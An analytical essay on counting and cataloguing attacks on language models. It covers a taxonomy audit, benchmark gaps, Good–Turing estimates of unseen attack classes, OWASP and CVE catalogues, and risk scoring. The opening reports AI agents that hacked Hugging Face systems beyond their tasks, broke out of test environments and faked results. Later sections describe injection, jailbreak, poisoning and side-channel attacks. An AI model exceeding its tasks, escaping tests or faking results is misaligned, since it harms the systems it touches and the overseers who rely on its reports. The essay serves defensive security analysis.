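Harm can also come from the model itself, without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that their actions departed from the goals of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also attributes the hack to OpenAI's agents. It draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by staff of two AI safety organisations,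 METR and Redwood Research. The harm is therefore much better established than in any of the web page cases. A threat model that starts with a list of possible outside attackers would miss this source of harm, but nccdavid's advice to treat the model itself as a potential attacker would include it. The incident was not isolated, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

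## Counts of published attacks and what they imply about undiscovered ones

Searches of web pages and forums can find only attacks that searchers already know how to recognise. Research papers describe many more kinds, including some that no criminal seems to have tried. Counting those kinds might therefore help estimate how many remain undiscovered, especially if the count also showed how fast new ones appear. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), a team at Palo Alto Networks, attempted a very large count of this kind in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*.

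### How the audit counted attacks

The team took 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to 10 April 2026, from a public database of research on attacks against language models. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack in each paper, with a description, an example and whether the paper claimed to have invented the attack. They told the model to leave out defences, broad headings such as "adversarial attacks" and anything done during training. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers and none in the other 69.

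Many of these mentions were of the same attack. Software merged different spellings and aliases, using more than 50 clusters of names the researchers had compiled by hand, which left 2,521 groups. The researchers also drew up a taxonomy with 507 lowest-level categories. Gemini categorized 95.2% of the groups, and simple name matching handled the rest. The researchers reviewed 161 groups that fitted no category and dropped them, mostly because they were too vague or out of scope.

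Only 401 of the leaves contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or their own reasoning. One of these is injection through a calendar invitation, which Miggo Security had demonstrated on Gemini in January 2026. This example shows that experts can list an attack before it reaches the research papers, but also that a collection of papers misses attacks described in product reports.

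Two experts checked 200 of the classifications and judged 92% of them correct. In a separate check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks that an expert found. All nine it missed were lesser-known attacks, which is a weakness in a study that people might use to look for unfamiliar ones. The database also lacked 18 of the 26 attack papers that another survey cited and that should have qualified, although Iyer and colleagues found the techniques from those 18 in papers that cited them.

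Excluding training-time attacks is a bigger limitation. Gemini came across 414 kinds anyway, and the team left them out of the taxonomy. A reader couldn't learn from this count that 250 poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, or that a model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues also placed every leaf in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's goals and six columns for kinds of technique, each defined by the defence that would stop it. For example, a model that could decode every cipher and misspelling would defeat everything in the "disguise" column. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. A tick means at least one of three large public benchmarks tests the cell, and a tick in brackets means it does so only slightly.

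| Goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images and sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (✓) | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 (✓) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, covers the four cells ticked in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover the other two. Together the benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks added no new cells. Iyer and colleagues say the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their own table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two.

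The 25% figure depends on counting cells. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, so counting leaves gives a coverage of about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may have few leaves only because few researchers have worked on it. That is reasonable, but the division into cells is also a choice, and merging two columns would change the percentage.

The empty bottom row is a more robust finding, since it stays empty however one divides the columns. One attack in that row, OverThink, made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers. Another, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. The six benchmarks score only the content of answers, not cost or delay, so a tester using them would count OverThink as harmless. The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks, because a 2026 paper, BenchOverflow,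 measures excessive output. Iyer and colleagues cite it as evidence of such attacks but did not include it in their audit.

An empty cell can also be misleading. The grid shows no attacks that steal information by indirect injection, and Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in their corpus. But two of their benchmarks test such attacks, and EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw are both examples. The cell is probably empty because the researchers placed 45 of the 49 indirect injection leaves under hijacking and the other four under disruption.

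The grid's rows come from STRIDE, an established scheme that sorts threats to software into six kinds. Iyer and colleagues dropped two, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else), because they thought these did not apply to attacks on a running model. A few months later, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, which often relies on a forged sender. That attack could still fit in the grid under hijacking, because the rows classify attacks by what the attacker wants.

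### How the number of classes depends on the divisions

Researchers often give the same attack different names. GCG, a 2023 automated search that found meaningless strings that bypass refusals, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another method for generating jailbreaks, appears under 11 names in 259 papers, so counting names would give 40 attacks instead of two.

The taxonomy also groups different techniques under the same leaf. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. Giving each of those techniques its own leaf would raise the total from 507 to at least 1,047. The same papers can therefore yield 4, 24, 507, more than 1,000 or 2,521 classes, and no single count is the correct one.

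Testers can do little with a broad category such as "steal information", so finer categories are more useful to them. But people and models agree less often on which finer category an attack belongs in. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, it chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5% of them, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. Two human experts who separately classified 115 attacks agreed on the cell for 86.1% and on the leaf for 70.4%.

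None of these numbers is a count of individual flaws either. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that software has an essentially unlimited supply of undiscovered flaws. He may well be right, but those flaws could all belong to a few classes.

### The novelty rate

For each half-year, Iyer and colleagues calculated the share of mentions in which a paper presented the attack as its own. The last column of the table gives the number of such claims per paper.

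| Period | Papers with attacks | Mentions | Claimed as new | Share of mentions | New claims per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
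| Jan–10 Apr 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The overall share is 18.4%. The rate has risen in each period since late 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Iyer and colleagues' claim that it has stabilised at about 18%. The figures also don't support their conclusion that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. Most mentions refer to older work, and an attack that a paper claims as new usually goes into an existing leaf of the taxonomy.

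Judging by the last column, the 18% may reflect how papers are usually written. Since 2024, the average paper has claimed between 1.2 and 1.4 new attacks and mentioned about seven or eight in all, as we would expect if most papers present one new attack and compare it with several old ones. The rate could stay near 18% for years whether researchers had found nearly all the possible classes or only a few.

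Other ways of counting produce very different rates. If each attack is counted once, 1,133 of the 2,521 groups, or 45%, were new in some paper in the collection. Iyer and colleagues call this an upper limit because they could not detect every false claim of novelty. The rate for whole categories is zero. Of the groups that fitted no leaf, 41 were supposedly new, and the researchers found none that needed its own category. But they had built their categories to cover these papers, so that result was close to guaranteed.

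The same problem affects comparisons between categories. Iyer and colleagues point to high novelty rates in service disruption (34.3%), information disclosure (39.6%) and decoding manipulation (41.5%) as signs of rapid growth in areas that benchmarks ignore. Jailbreaking has a rate of only 21.9%, but hundreds of papers mention the same few famous jailbreaks, and each mention lowers the rate. Dividing the new claims by the number of groups instead gives 45% to 55% for every category, with service disruption the lowest.

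### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a better method for estimating what a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes. If n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them, then the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is about

f₁/n

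Suppose a company sorts 1,000 reports of successful attacks on its assistant into classes, and 60 of the classes contain only one report. The estimated chance that the next report will belong to a class the company has not seen is 60/1,000, or about 6%.

This works because any one of the 1,000 reports can be treated as new and compared with the other 999. It would reveal a new class only if none of the others belonged to its class, which is true of exactly 60 reports. Algebra gives nearly the same result. If a class makes up a share p of all attacks, it appears exactly once in n reports with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to f₁/n. The chance that it is absent from the n reports and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. These two quantities are almost equal for a rare class, and the estimate doesn't require knowing p or the number of classes. The estimate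 is slightly too high on average because it has one fewer factor of (1 − p).

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology into software testing by applying it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software. In one test, each input was an observation, and its species was the path it took through a program that opens JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives about a seven in a million chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any input that did would have to take a new path. The estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

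The 6% in the invented example estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a new class, not the share of classes that the company has yet to find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three quantities: the chance that the next observation is new, the number of new kinds that a further search will find, and the total number that exist. Böhme estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If 30 of the company's classes appear exactly twice, the formula gives 60 unseen classes. This is best treated as a minimum, because thousands of extremely rare classes could together account for a small part of the 6%.

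Forecasts of new discoveries are also limited in range. As Eriksson explains, nobody can predict very far ahead without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. The furthest reliable forecast, as a multiple of the search so far, grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so squaring that number roughly doubles the multiple.

### Why published attacks do not fit the method

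The method assumes that each observation is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay the same. Published attacks break both assumptions.

Researchers choose what to publish partly for its novelty, so someone who finds that an old attack works on another product has little to write about. In the extreme case where every paper described a new class, each class would appear once and the estimate would be 100%, whether ten or ten thousand classes remained undiscovered. Böhme excludes testing tools that design every test to find something new for essentially this reason. Counting all the mentions would not solve the problem, because the 376 papers that mention GCG did not discover it independently.

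Attackers also adapt, as Böhme's fuzzer did in a simple way by keeping inputs that had found new paths and varying them. Nearly six hours into the test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it then rose sharply and was close to 5,000 by 12 hours. The estimates recovered because the program stayed the same and the fuzzer eventually ran out of new paths to build on. But people who attack language models keep changing their methods, because they copy attacks that succeed and try something else when a new defence appears.

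New features make the estimate even less reliable. Suppose the company's 1,000 reports had all concerned a chatbot without tools, and no class had appeared only once. The estimate would be zero, but if the company then connected the chatbot to a mailbox, the old reports would contain no information about attacks through email. Something similar happened across the field. In the audit by Iyer and colleagues, the hijacking of systems and tools grew from 5% of attack groups in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026.

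Even with perfect sampling, the estimate would depend on how attacks are sorted into classes. If 20 of the company's 60 one-off classes were old attacks under new names, the estimate should be 4% instead of 6%. If a few catch-all headings absorbed all 60, the estimate would be zero. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they classify species. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts, shown two pictures of bumblebees, correctly judged whether they were the same species only 60% of the time.

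The estimate can't serve as a ceiling or a floor because it has errors in both directions. Selection for novelty biases it upward, but researchers also concentrate on popular subjects (bypassing safety training accounts for 74.4% of the leaves), which biases it downward by hiding classes that might be common elsewhere.

### Data that would make the estimate usable

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using the same formula to decide when ordinary software is ready for release. They accept that public bug archives are no use for this and recommend automatically recording how many users each bug affects instead. People usually file only one report per bug, however many users ran into it, so nearly every bug in an archive would appear once. Archives also mix many versions of the software.

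Their "upper bound" holds only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the trials. A developer who wanted a reliable upper bound would have to add a margin for error.

A usable record for a language model product would cover one version with a fixed set of features and defences. The testers would need to use the same approach throughout and report repeats of old attacks as carefully as new ones. Someone would have to define the classes beforehand and check that different people classify attacks the same way. The record should also include failures. If the company's 1,000 successes came from 100,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt would succeed with a new class is 60/100,000, or 0.06%, compared with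 6% if only successes are counted.

Some existing tests record part of this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme that received 113 reports of jailbreaks and used activity logs to estimate how many hours the testers had spent. This sample is small for the purpose, because one more or one fewer class that appears once would change the estimate for undiscovered classes by almost a percentage point. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries a series of attack strategies on each harmful task and records which one succeeds first. This shows how quickly known strategies work, but testing a fixed series can't reveal strategies outside it.

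*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) suggests a simpler check for lists of model errors, most of which give only a final count. A developer could take the recorded failures of a single system, draw random samples of increasing size and count the kinds of failure in each. If the number of kinds is still rising when the sample includes every recorded failure, the list is probably incomplete. If it has levelled off, the same kind of testing is unlikely to find many more kinds.

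Even then, the result would apply only to attacks that the testers can recognise. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes this point about fuzzers, which may trigger a flaw that goes unnoticed because the software checks only for crashes. A company that examined every word its assistant wrote could get an estimate near zero from a million observations, while someone on the network worked out users' questions from the size of the encrypted replies.

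## Threat catalogues and vulnerability registers

Someone has to define classes of attack before anyone can count them. Developers seldom have to define them from scratch, because they can take them from a published threat catalogue. How useful a catalogue is to developers depends on how quickly its maintainers add new attacks and how much detail they include.

### What each catalogue records

The main public lists differ in what a single entry describes.

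| List | What one entry describes | Who decides | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 lists | A broad risk, ranked from 1 to 10 | Volunteers, mainly from the security industry | Expert judgement; for the LLM list, also incident records since 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique used against AI systems | MITRE | An observed attack or a demonstration |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A term in a classification of attacks and defences | NIST and its co-authors | Published research |
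| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A kind of weakness, such as SQL injection | MITRE, with outside proposals | A mistake that recurs in many products |
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One flaw in one product | Authorised organisations, often the vendor | A report of that flaw |

EchoLeak, the theft of data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, would appear differently in CVE, CWE, ATLAS and OWASP's list. CVE has a numbered entry for the specific flaw in Copilot. CWE's category for it is injection, which covers many other flaws. ATLAS has a technique called indirect prompt injection, which covers the step where the email's text influenced the model. In OWASP's list, the attack belongs under the broad risk of prompt injection, with many others that have little else in common.

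The lists sometimes define the same term differently. ATLAS numbers jailbreaks separately from direct and indirect prompt injection. OWASP (2024) cites those numbers but defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A tester who follows OWASP could therefore report a prompt injection where a tester who follows ATLAS would report a jailbreak.

OWASP's definition is also very broad, covering any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even by accident. In one of its examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a model to improve a CV and triggers the detection.

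### Votes and incidents in the OWASP ranking

OWASP is a non-profit foundation, and its lists have no legal force. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, points out that auditors and large customers still treat the lists as a baseline.

Contributors ranked the LLM risks by vote alone until the edition of 3 August 2026, which also used incident records. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, describes the method. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

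Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

Defences may keep the count low, as OWASP suggests, but there are other possible causes. Criminals may not yet use prompt injection much, as the searches by Google and Proofpoint suggest, or the evidence may stay in private logs. People who file reports may also record the result instead of the cause, so an injected instruction that leaks a mailbox counts as information disclosure. Defences are a slightly doubtful explanation because Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve they tested, although most criminals probably make less effort. OWASP could test its explanation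 by checking whether companies with weak defences have more incidents.

The published weights don't fully explain the ranking either. With prompt injection first in the vote and eleventh in the incident record, a weighted average of ranks would give it a score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. The vote and the record agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. Presumably, OWASP combined something more detailed than ranks, such as vote shares, or the project's leaders used their own judgement.

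Misinformation, which is false or misleading output that seems credible enough for a person or another program to rely on, had the opposite pattern. It came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and ended up seventh in the ranking. Misinformation needs no attacker, so a high place in the ranking doesn't always mean that a risk is a common form of attack.

Giving most of the weight to a vote helps a list cover new attacks, because experts can vote for a danger they have seen only in a laboratory. Incident records can't include an attack until it has harmed someone and someone has reported it. The experts may have commercial interests, though. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of contributors, and security companies sponsor the project and contribute to the lists. A company that sells protection against prompt injection has a reason to want prompt injection ranked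 first.

### What changed between editions

OWASP published its first list of risks for LLM applications on 1 August 2023 and revised it that October. The "2025" edition came out on 18 November 2024. The table gives each risk's place in the three editions, using the 2026 names where they exist.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
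| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | None | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | Split between two others | Split between two others |
| Model theft | 10 | Part of unbounded consumption | Part of unbounded consumption |

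The two headings OWASP added in its 2025 edition followed developments that were already well under way. It added system prompt leakage because of real attacks and requests from contributors, more than two years after people made a Twitter bot reveal its instructions in September 2022. The other new heading covers attacks on retrieval, such as one customer's search returning another customer's documents from a shared database. Many applications already used retrieval when OWASP added the heading.

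The November 2024 edition of OWASP's list dropped two headings at an unlucky time. OWASP made model theft part of unbounded consumption eight months after Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover the final layer of commercial models. It also split insecure plugin design between supply chain, which covers where a tool came from, and excessive agency, which covers what the tool may do. Anthropic introduced MCP that same month, and researchers demonstrated tool poisoning less than five months later.

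The 2026 edition of OWASP's list adds no categories. According to Respan, OWASP expanded the existing ones because it thought thin new categories would split up the list for no gain. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and data and model poisoning includes fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. System prompt leakage was renamed hidden context exposure and now also covers material the user doesn't normally see, such as tool descriptions and policy documents.

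Improper output handling now includes programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's answer, which is how EchoLeak sent out its stolen data. But OWASP had already described the basic route in 2024. One of its examples of prompt injection was a web page that makes a model insert an image whose address leaks the user's private conversation. That example was public about two months before Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. Anyone at Microsoft who read it would have learned that images can leak data, but not that one of Microsoft's own approved sites would pass the request on to an attacker.

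Renumbering also makes references ambiguous. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption in 2026. A test report that mentions LLM06 without a year could refer to any of the three.

OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models that serve as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. Many products, including the imaginary email assistant, need both. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* mentions goal hijacking and rogue agents among the agentic headings. The rogue agents heading existed seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that catalogues can include risks before such events occur.

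OWASP's advice on prompt injection has also changed. In 2024, its first suggestion was to restrict the model through its system prompt, partly by telling it to ignore attempts to change its instructions. Limited privileges and human approval came further down the list. By 2026, OWASP considered the most effective approach to be assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can do when that happens. This fits the tests in which adaptive attackers nearly always beat prompt-based defences.

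### Five attacks and their first entries

Five attacks from earlier sections entered the catalogues in very different ways. In the table, "no separate heading" means the attack isn't one of the ten risks, though a broader risk may cover it. A question mark means the entry is uncertain.

| Attack | First demonstration | OWASP's LLM list | Other catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Under prompt injection, a heading since August 2023; defined separately by November 2024 | ATLAS, by November 2024 |
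| Tool poisoning | April 2025 | No separate heading in August 2026 | OWASP's agentic list, December 2025 (?) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | No separate heading in August 2026; jailbreaking in general by November 2024 | ATLAS has jailbreaking in general, by November 2024 |
| Traffic side channels | March 2024 for token lengths; November 2025 for topics | August 2026, under sensitive information disclosure | Unclear |
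| Forged trusted data | July 2026 | No separate heading in August 2026 | Unclear |

Indirect prompt injection entered the catalogues most easily. OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its first list, six months after Greshake and colleagues published their attack. The 2025 edition cites their paper and defines the indirect form.

Tool poisoning, in which an attacker writes the tool description, is harder to place because several headings in the 2026 list could cover part of it, including supply chain, excessive agency and prompt injection. Hidden context exposure also mentions tool descriptions, but it concerns attackers who read them. Tool poisoning fits more naturally in the agentic list.

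A broad heading such as "prompt injection" can give a tester little help in finding a specific attack like many-shot jailbreaking. OWASP's 2025 edition, published seven months after the attack, gives nine example scenarios for prompt injection. They include meaningless strings, several languages and instructions split into pieces. None uses a long prompt full of harmful questions and answers, as many-shot jailbreaking does, so a tester could try all nine and still miss the attack.

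The entry on traffic side channels came late but is fairly specific. In the 2025 edition, the common examples of sensitive information disclosure all concern the content of a model's outputs. According to Respan, the 2026 edition also lists timing, token length, log-probabilities and signs that a stored answer was reused. These cover the weaknesses behind Whisper Leak and part of the attack on the final layer. Respan says developers should apply the same classification and redaction rules to these leaks as to the response itself. This advice is less convincing, because a filter that removes names from an answer can't remove the length of an encrypted message.

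Choi and colleagues published their forged-data attack only a few weeks before the 2026 edition, so it would be unfair to expect a heading for it. OWASP's definition of indirect prompt injection probably covers the attack anyway, because the forged record is outside content that changes the model's behaviour in an unintended way. But the definition is too broad for a tester to work out from it what to forge.

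Some of these delays reflect how often OWASP publishes. About 15 months passed between the first edition and the second, and about 20 between the second and the third. An attack that appears at a random time in a 20-month gap waits ten months on average for the next edition, even if everyone recognises its importance at once.

### Why CVE suits software better than models

A CVE entry identifies a flaw in a product and normally lists the affected versions, so users can check their version and install the fix. This works well for a library that mishandles file names, because each version of the code either contains the mistake or doesn't.

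A model's behaviour is harder to describe in a vulnerability register. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on models from four companies, so no single vendor could repair it. Giving each model its own entry would repeat the same description with every release. The attack's chance of success also rose gradually with the number of examples, so there was no clear point at which a model became vulnerable. Even a good defence may only make the attack succeed less often, so users can't get a clear yes or no on whether the flaw is still there.

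Vulnerabilities are easier to catalogue when they are in the ordinary code that turns a model's output into an action. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) studied 529 vulnerabilities in software for building and running language models. One was in llama_index, a library that ran model-written Python code without adequate checks or isolation, so anyone who could influence the prompt could run commands on the server. The flaw has a CVE entry, and the library's maintainers could fix it without changing the model.

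CVE has similar entries for a component of LangChain that passed a model's queries straight to a database, and for a web interface that displayed a model's output without removing scripts. OWASP cites a CVE entry for prompt injection in an email assistant. So the CVE programme accepts prompt injection when someone can tie it to a product. But fixing llama_index didn't make any model harder to deceive, and another library with the same mistake would need its own entry.

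Cloud services are another awkward case because the provider can fix a flaw without customers installing anything, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The CVE entry still gave customers a public record of the flaw, which they might not otherwise have had.

CWE can describe a shared mistake once instead of product by product. Its maintainers have added CWE-1426, for software that uses a generative model's output without validating it properly, and CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts from outside text that the model can't distinguish from the developer's instructions. Both entries place the weakness in the software around the model. This is practical because programmers can change that software, but it doesn't fit well when a user types a jailbreak into an ordinary chatbot.

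### What the 529 vulnerabilities were

Wang and colleagues began with 567 popular open-source repositories. They searched CVE records, GitHub's advisories, reports from four security companies, and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. This gave them more than 4,100 reports. After removing old, irrelevant and duplicate ones, they read 597 by hand and kept 529, which dated from January 2023 to October 2024 and affected 75 projects.

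The table gives the most common kinds of flaw. The percentages are shares of all 529.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 130 | 24.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script | 33 | 6.2% |
| Code injection | The program runs an attacker's text as code | 29 | 5.5% |
| Incorrect privileges | The program gives someone more power than it should | 29 | 5.5% |
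| Unvalidated model output (CWE-1426) | The program trusts what the model wrote | 28 | 5.3% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | Opening a file can run code hidden in it | 27 | 5.1% |
| Command injection | An attacker's text becomes a system command | 26 | 4.9% |
| Server-side request forgery | A trusted server fetches something for an outsider | 25 | 4.7% |

Only CWE-1426 is specific to generative models. The others existed long before language models and affect all sorts of software. One example is a path traversal flaw in TorchServe, a program that runs models for other software. An attacker could upload an archive whose file names led out of the intended folder, making TorchServe overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

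Unsafe loading is also an old problem, but it matters more when people download models from strangers. A flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library allowed a malicious model file to run an attacker's commands when opened. A user who thinks of a model as a large file of numbers may not expect this.

Researchers can use these records to check repairs, which is difficult for model behaviour. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities, or 56.7%. About 8% of the fixes didn't work properly, and 34 vulnerabilities came back. People can also learn to classify such flaws consistently. Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample and scored 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. After clarifying the definitions, they scored 0.91 on a new sample.

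The study attributes 242 vulnerabilities to poor control of resources such as files and memory, but the counts for the kinds listed under that heading add up to 226. The difference doesn't affect the main result.

The distribution partly reflects where people looked. Four projects account for 178 of the vulnerabilities, about a third. Of the 597 reports the researchers read by hand, 397 came from huntr, where people had a financial reason to search. The study also leaves out closed products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it ends just before Anthropic introduced MCP. Only four of the vulnerabilities are in plugins and external tools, but that count is weak evidence about agents in 2026.

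The study covered flaws in the surrounding software and set aside jailbreaks and model backdoors because other researchers had already studied them at length, so its 5.3% figure does not measure the model's share of the total danger. The figure also depends on how people classify their reports. In the LangChain case, an attacker's prompt led the model to write a malicious database query, which one person might call prompt injection and another query injection. If OWASP's incident records contain many cases like this, they could help explain why prompt injection ranked so low.

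### What an incomplete list can still do

An incomplete list can still be useful. Most companies couldn't test all 507 categories in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, but a ranking of ten risks gives them somewhere to start. According to Invicti, OWASP states that neither its LLM list nor its agentic list covers everything by itself.

Common names also help people combine their work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their own survey against OWASP's list, ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps the list's ten risks to nine other schemes, including ATLAS, CWE and two NIST documents, though not NIST AI 100-2. A company that has tested against ATLAS can use the appendix to see which of OWASP's risks it has already covered.

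Sorting attacks under separate headings makes combinations easier to miss. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of an attacker who uses unusual characters to hide an instruction in a document, waits for the application to retrieve it, makes the model reveal its prompt and uses a tool with too many privileges. That attack could involve prompt injection, vector and embedding weaknesses, hidden context exposure and excessive agency in OWASP's list. A company that gave each heading to a different tester might find four minor problems and never connect them.

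Some headings also work better than others against attacks that nobody has listed. Excessive agency, for example, applies whatever caused the model to misbehave. Its remedy is to limit what the model can reach, as David C and nccdavid recommend. OWASP's 2026 edition makes the same point: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Such limits don't depend on a complete list of prompts, but they cover only the routes out of the system that the developer knows about, so they don't address side channels.

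## Risk assessments and deployment decisions

A company deciding whether to deploy an assistant often starts its risk assessment from a threat catalogue. For each listed threat, it estimates the chance of a loss in the next year and the size of that loss, then multiplies the two to get the expected loss. It adds up the expected losses and compares the total with what the assistant is worth.

Suppose the list contains eight threats, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is 8 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $8,000 a year. If the assistant saves $30,000 a year, deploying it looks like a good decision. But suppose a ninth threat, which nobody has listed, has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss. It adds $50,000, so the real expected loss is $58,000 a year and the assistant costs more than it saves.

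The company would not find the mistake by improving its estimates for the eight listed threats. Even if it proved all eight harmless, the ninth would still carry an expected loss of $50,000. The company can't estimate that loss because nobody there knows the threat exists.

It can, however, limit how much any incident could cost. Suppose spending limits and narrow access cap every loss at $50,000. The ninth threat then adds at most $2,500 and the eight listed threats at most $4,000, for a total of at most $6,500. This is a good reason to follow David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to assume that an attacker can use the model's tools directly. This total is right only if the limits also hold against the ninth threat, and an attack that nobody has thought of may well get around them.

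### Severity scores

Most companies lack the records to estimate yearly probabilities for attacks on language models, so they may rank threats by severity instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined whether CVSS and three similar schemes (DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC) can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and data poisoning. GPT-4o, a Llama model and Perplexity AI rated every attack on every factor. The researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them.

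Many of the schemes' factors hardly varied across the 56 attacks. CVSS records whether an attack can be carried out over a network, and 55 of them could. SSVC records whether anyone has shown that an attack works, and someone had for 53 of them. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing schemes are inadequate for attacks on language models.

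Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion because they measured variation mainly within each type of attack, where similar ratings are to be expected. Harm ratings do differ between types, since stealing a model damages confidentiality and poisoning it mainly damages integrity. Total scores can also vary widely within a type. The eight poisoning attacks have CVSS scores from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical).

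Averaging three answers may also have hidden some variation, because it pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. To check that the models could rate flaws properly, the researchers compared the models' ratings of nine older software vulnerabilities with the official ones. The models did well, but they may have seen the official ratings in training, since those had been public for years.

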